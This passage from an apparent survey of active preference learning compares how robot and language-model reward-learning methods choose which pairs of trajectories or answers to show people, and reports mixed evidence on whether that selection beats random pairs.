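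After each answer, an extended Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements) updates the belief using that answer alone. The program can then draw 100 networks from the belief and use them to compute the information gain of the pairs in the pool.

The main experiments used 12 sets of recorded trajectories, from simulated walking robots, a robot hand and mazes, with 60 simulated answers per run. The method predicted held-out answers at least as well as four alternatives. It trained about five times as fast as a set of five networks. Information gain was the only score that did at least as well as random questions for all five methods. However, when Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the learned rewards, all the methods performed similarly despite the better predictions.

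None of the methods did well on labels from crowd workers. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to the workers' differing preferences, which a single-peaked belief can't represent.

A program could also search for pairs that maximise the information gain about a neural reward, instead of picking them from recordings. But the search might produce motions unlike anything in the training data, where the network's uncertainty estimates are least reliable.

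*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) builds its pool without recordings or simulation. It draws feature values at random from their feasible ranges, treats each set of values as an "imagined" trajectory and picks pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. Many of these trajectories are physically impossible, but the answers can still be useful for learning the reward. Filling the pool takes very little computation because the program never has to find controls that produce the features. However, there is no motion to watch, so whoever answers has to judge each trajectory by its feature values.

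### Candidate answers from language models

Language models are usually trained on comparisons too, with a pool of answers that the model generates. Sampling is the natural choice here because a program cannot adjust text smoothly. In *ActiveDPO* (2025), the current model writes several pairs of answers to each prompt, the program selects a batch of pairs, and a person says which answer in each pair is better. The model then trains directly on these preferences, without a separate reward function, and generates a new pool.

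Researchers disagree about which pairs to select. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties because they are the most ambiguous. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) favours pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, which earlier results suggest are good for training. The two papers have different aims, since a near-tie can help determine a reward model, while a clear gap shows the language model what to imitate. The person comparing a near-tie may also be as unsure as the program.

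It's also unclear how much selection helps. Melikidze and colleagues report matching or beating static datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit over random pairs when the model keeps generating new answers as it trains. The paper tested only one selection strategy, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. It suggests that the sampled answers were already varied and that the models had learned a lot before this stage. Neither is true of a robot that starts with random controls and no information about what its user wants, so random questions will probably work less well for such a robot.
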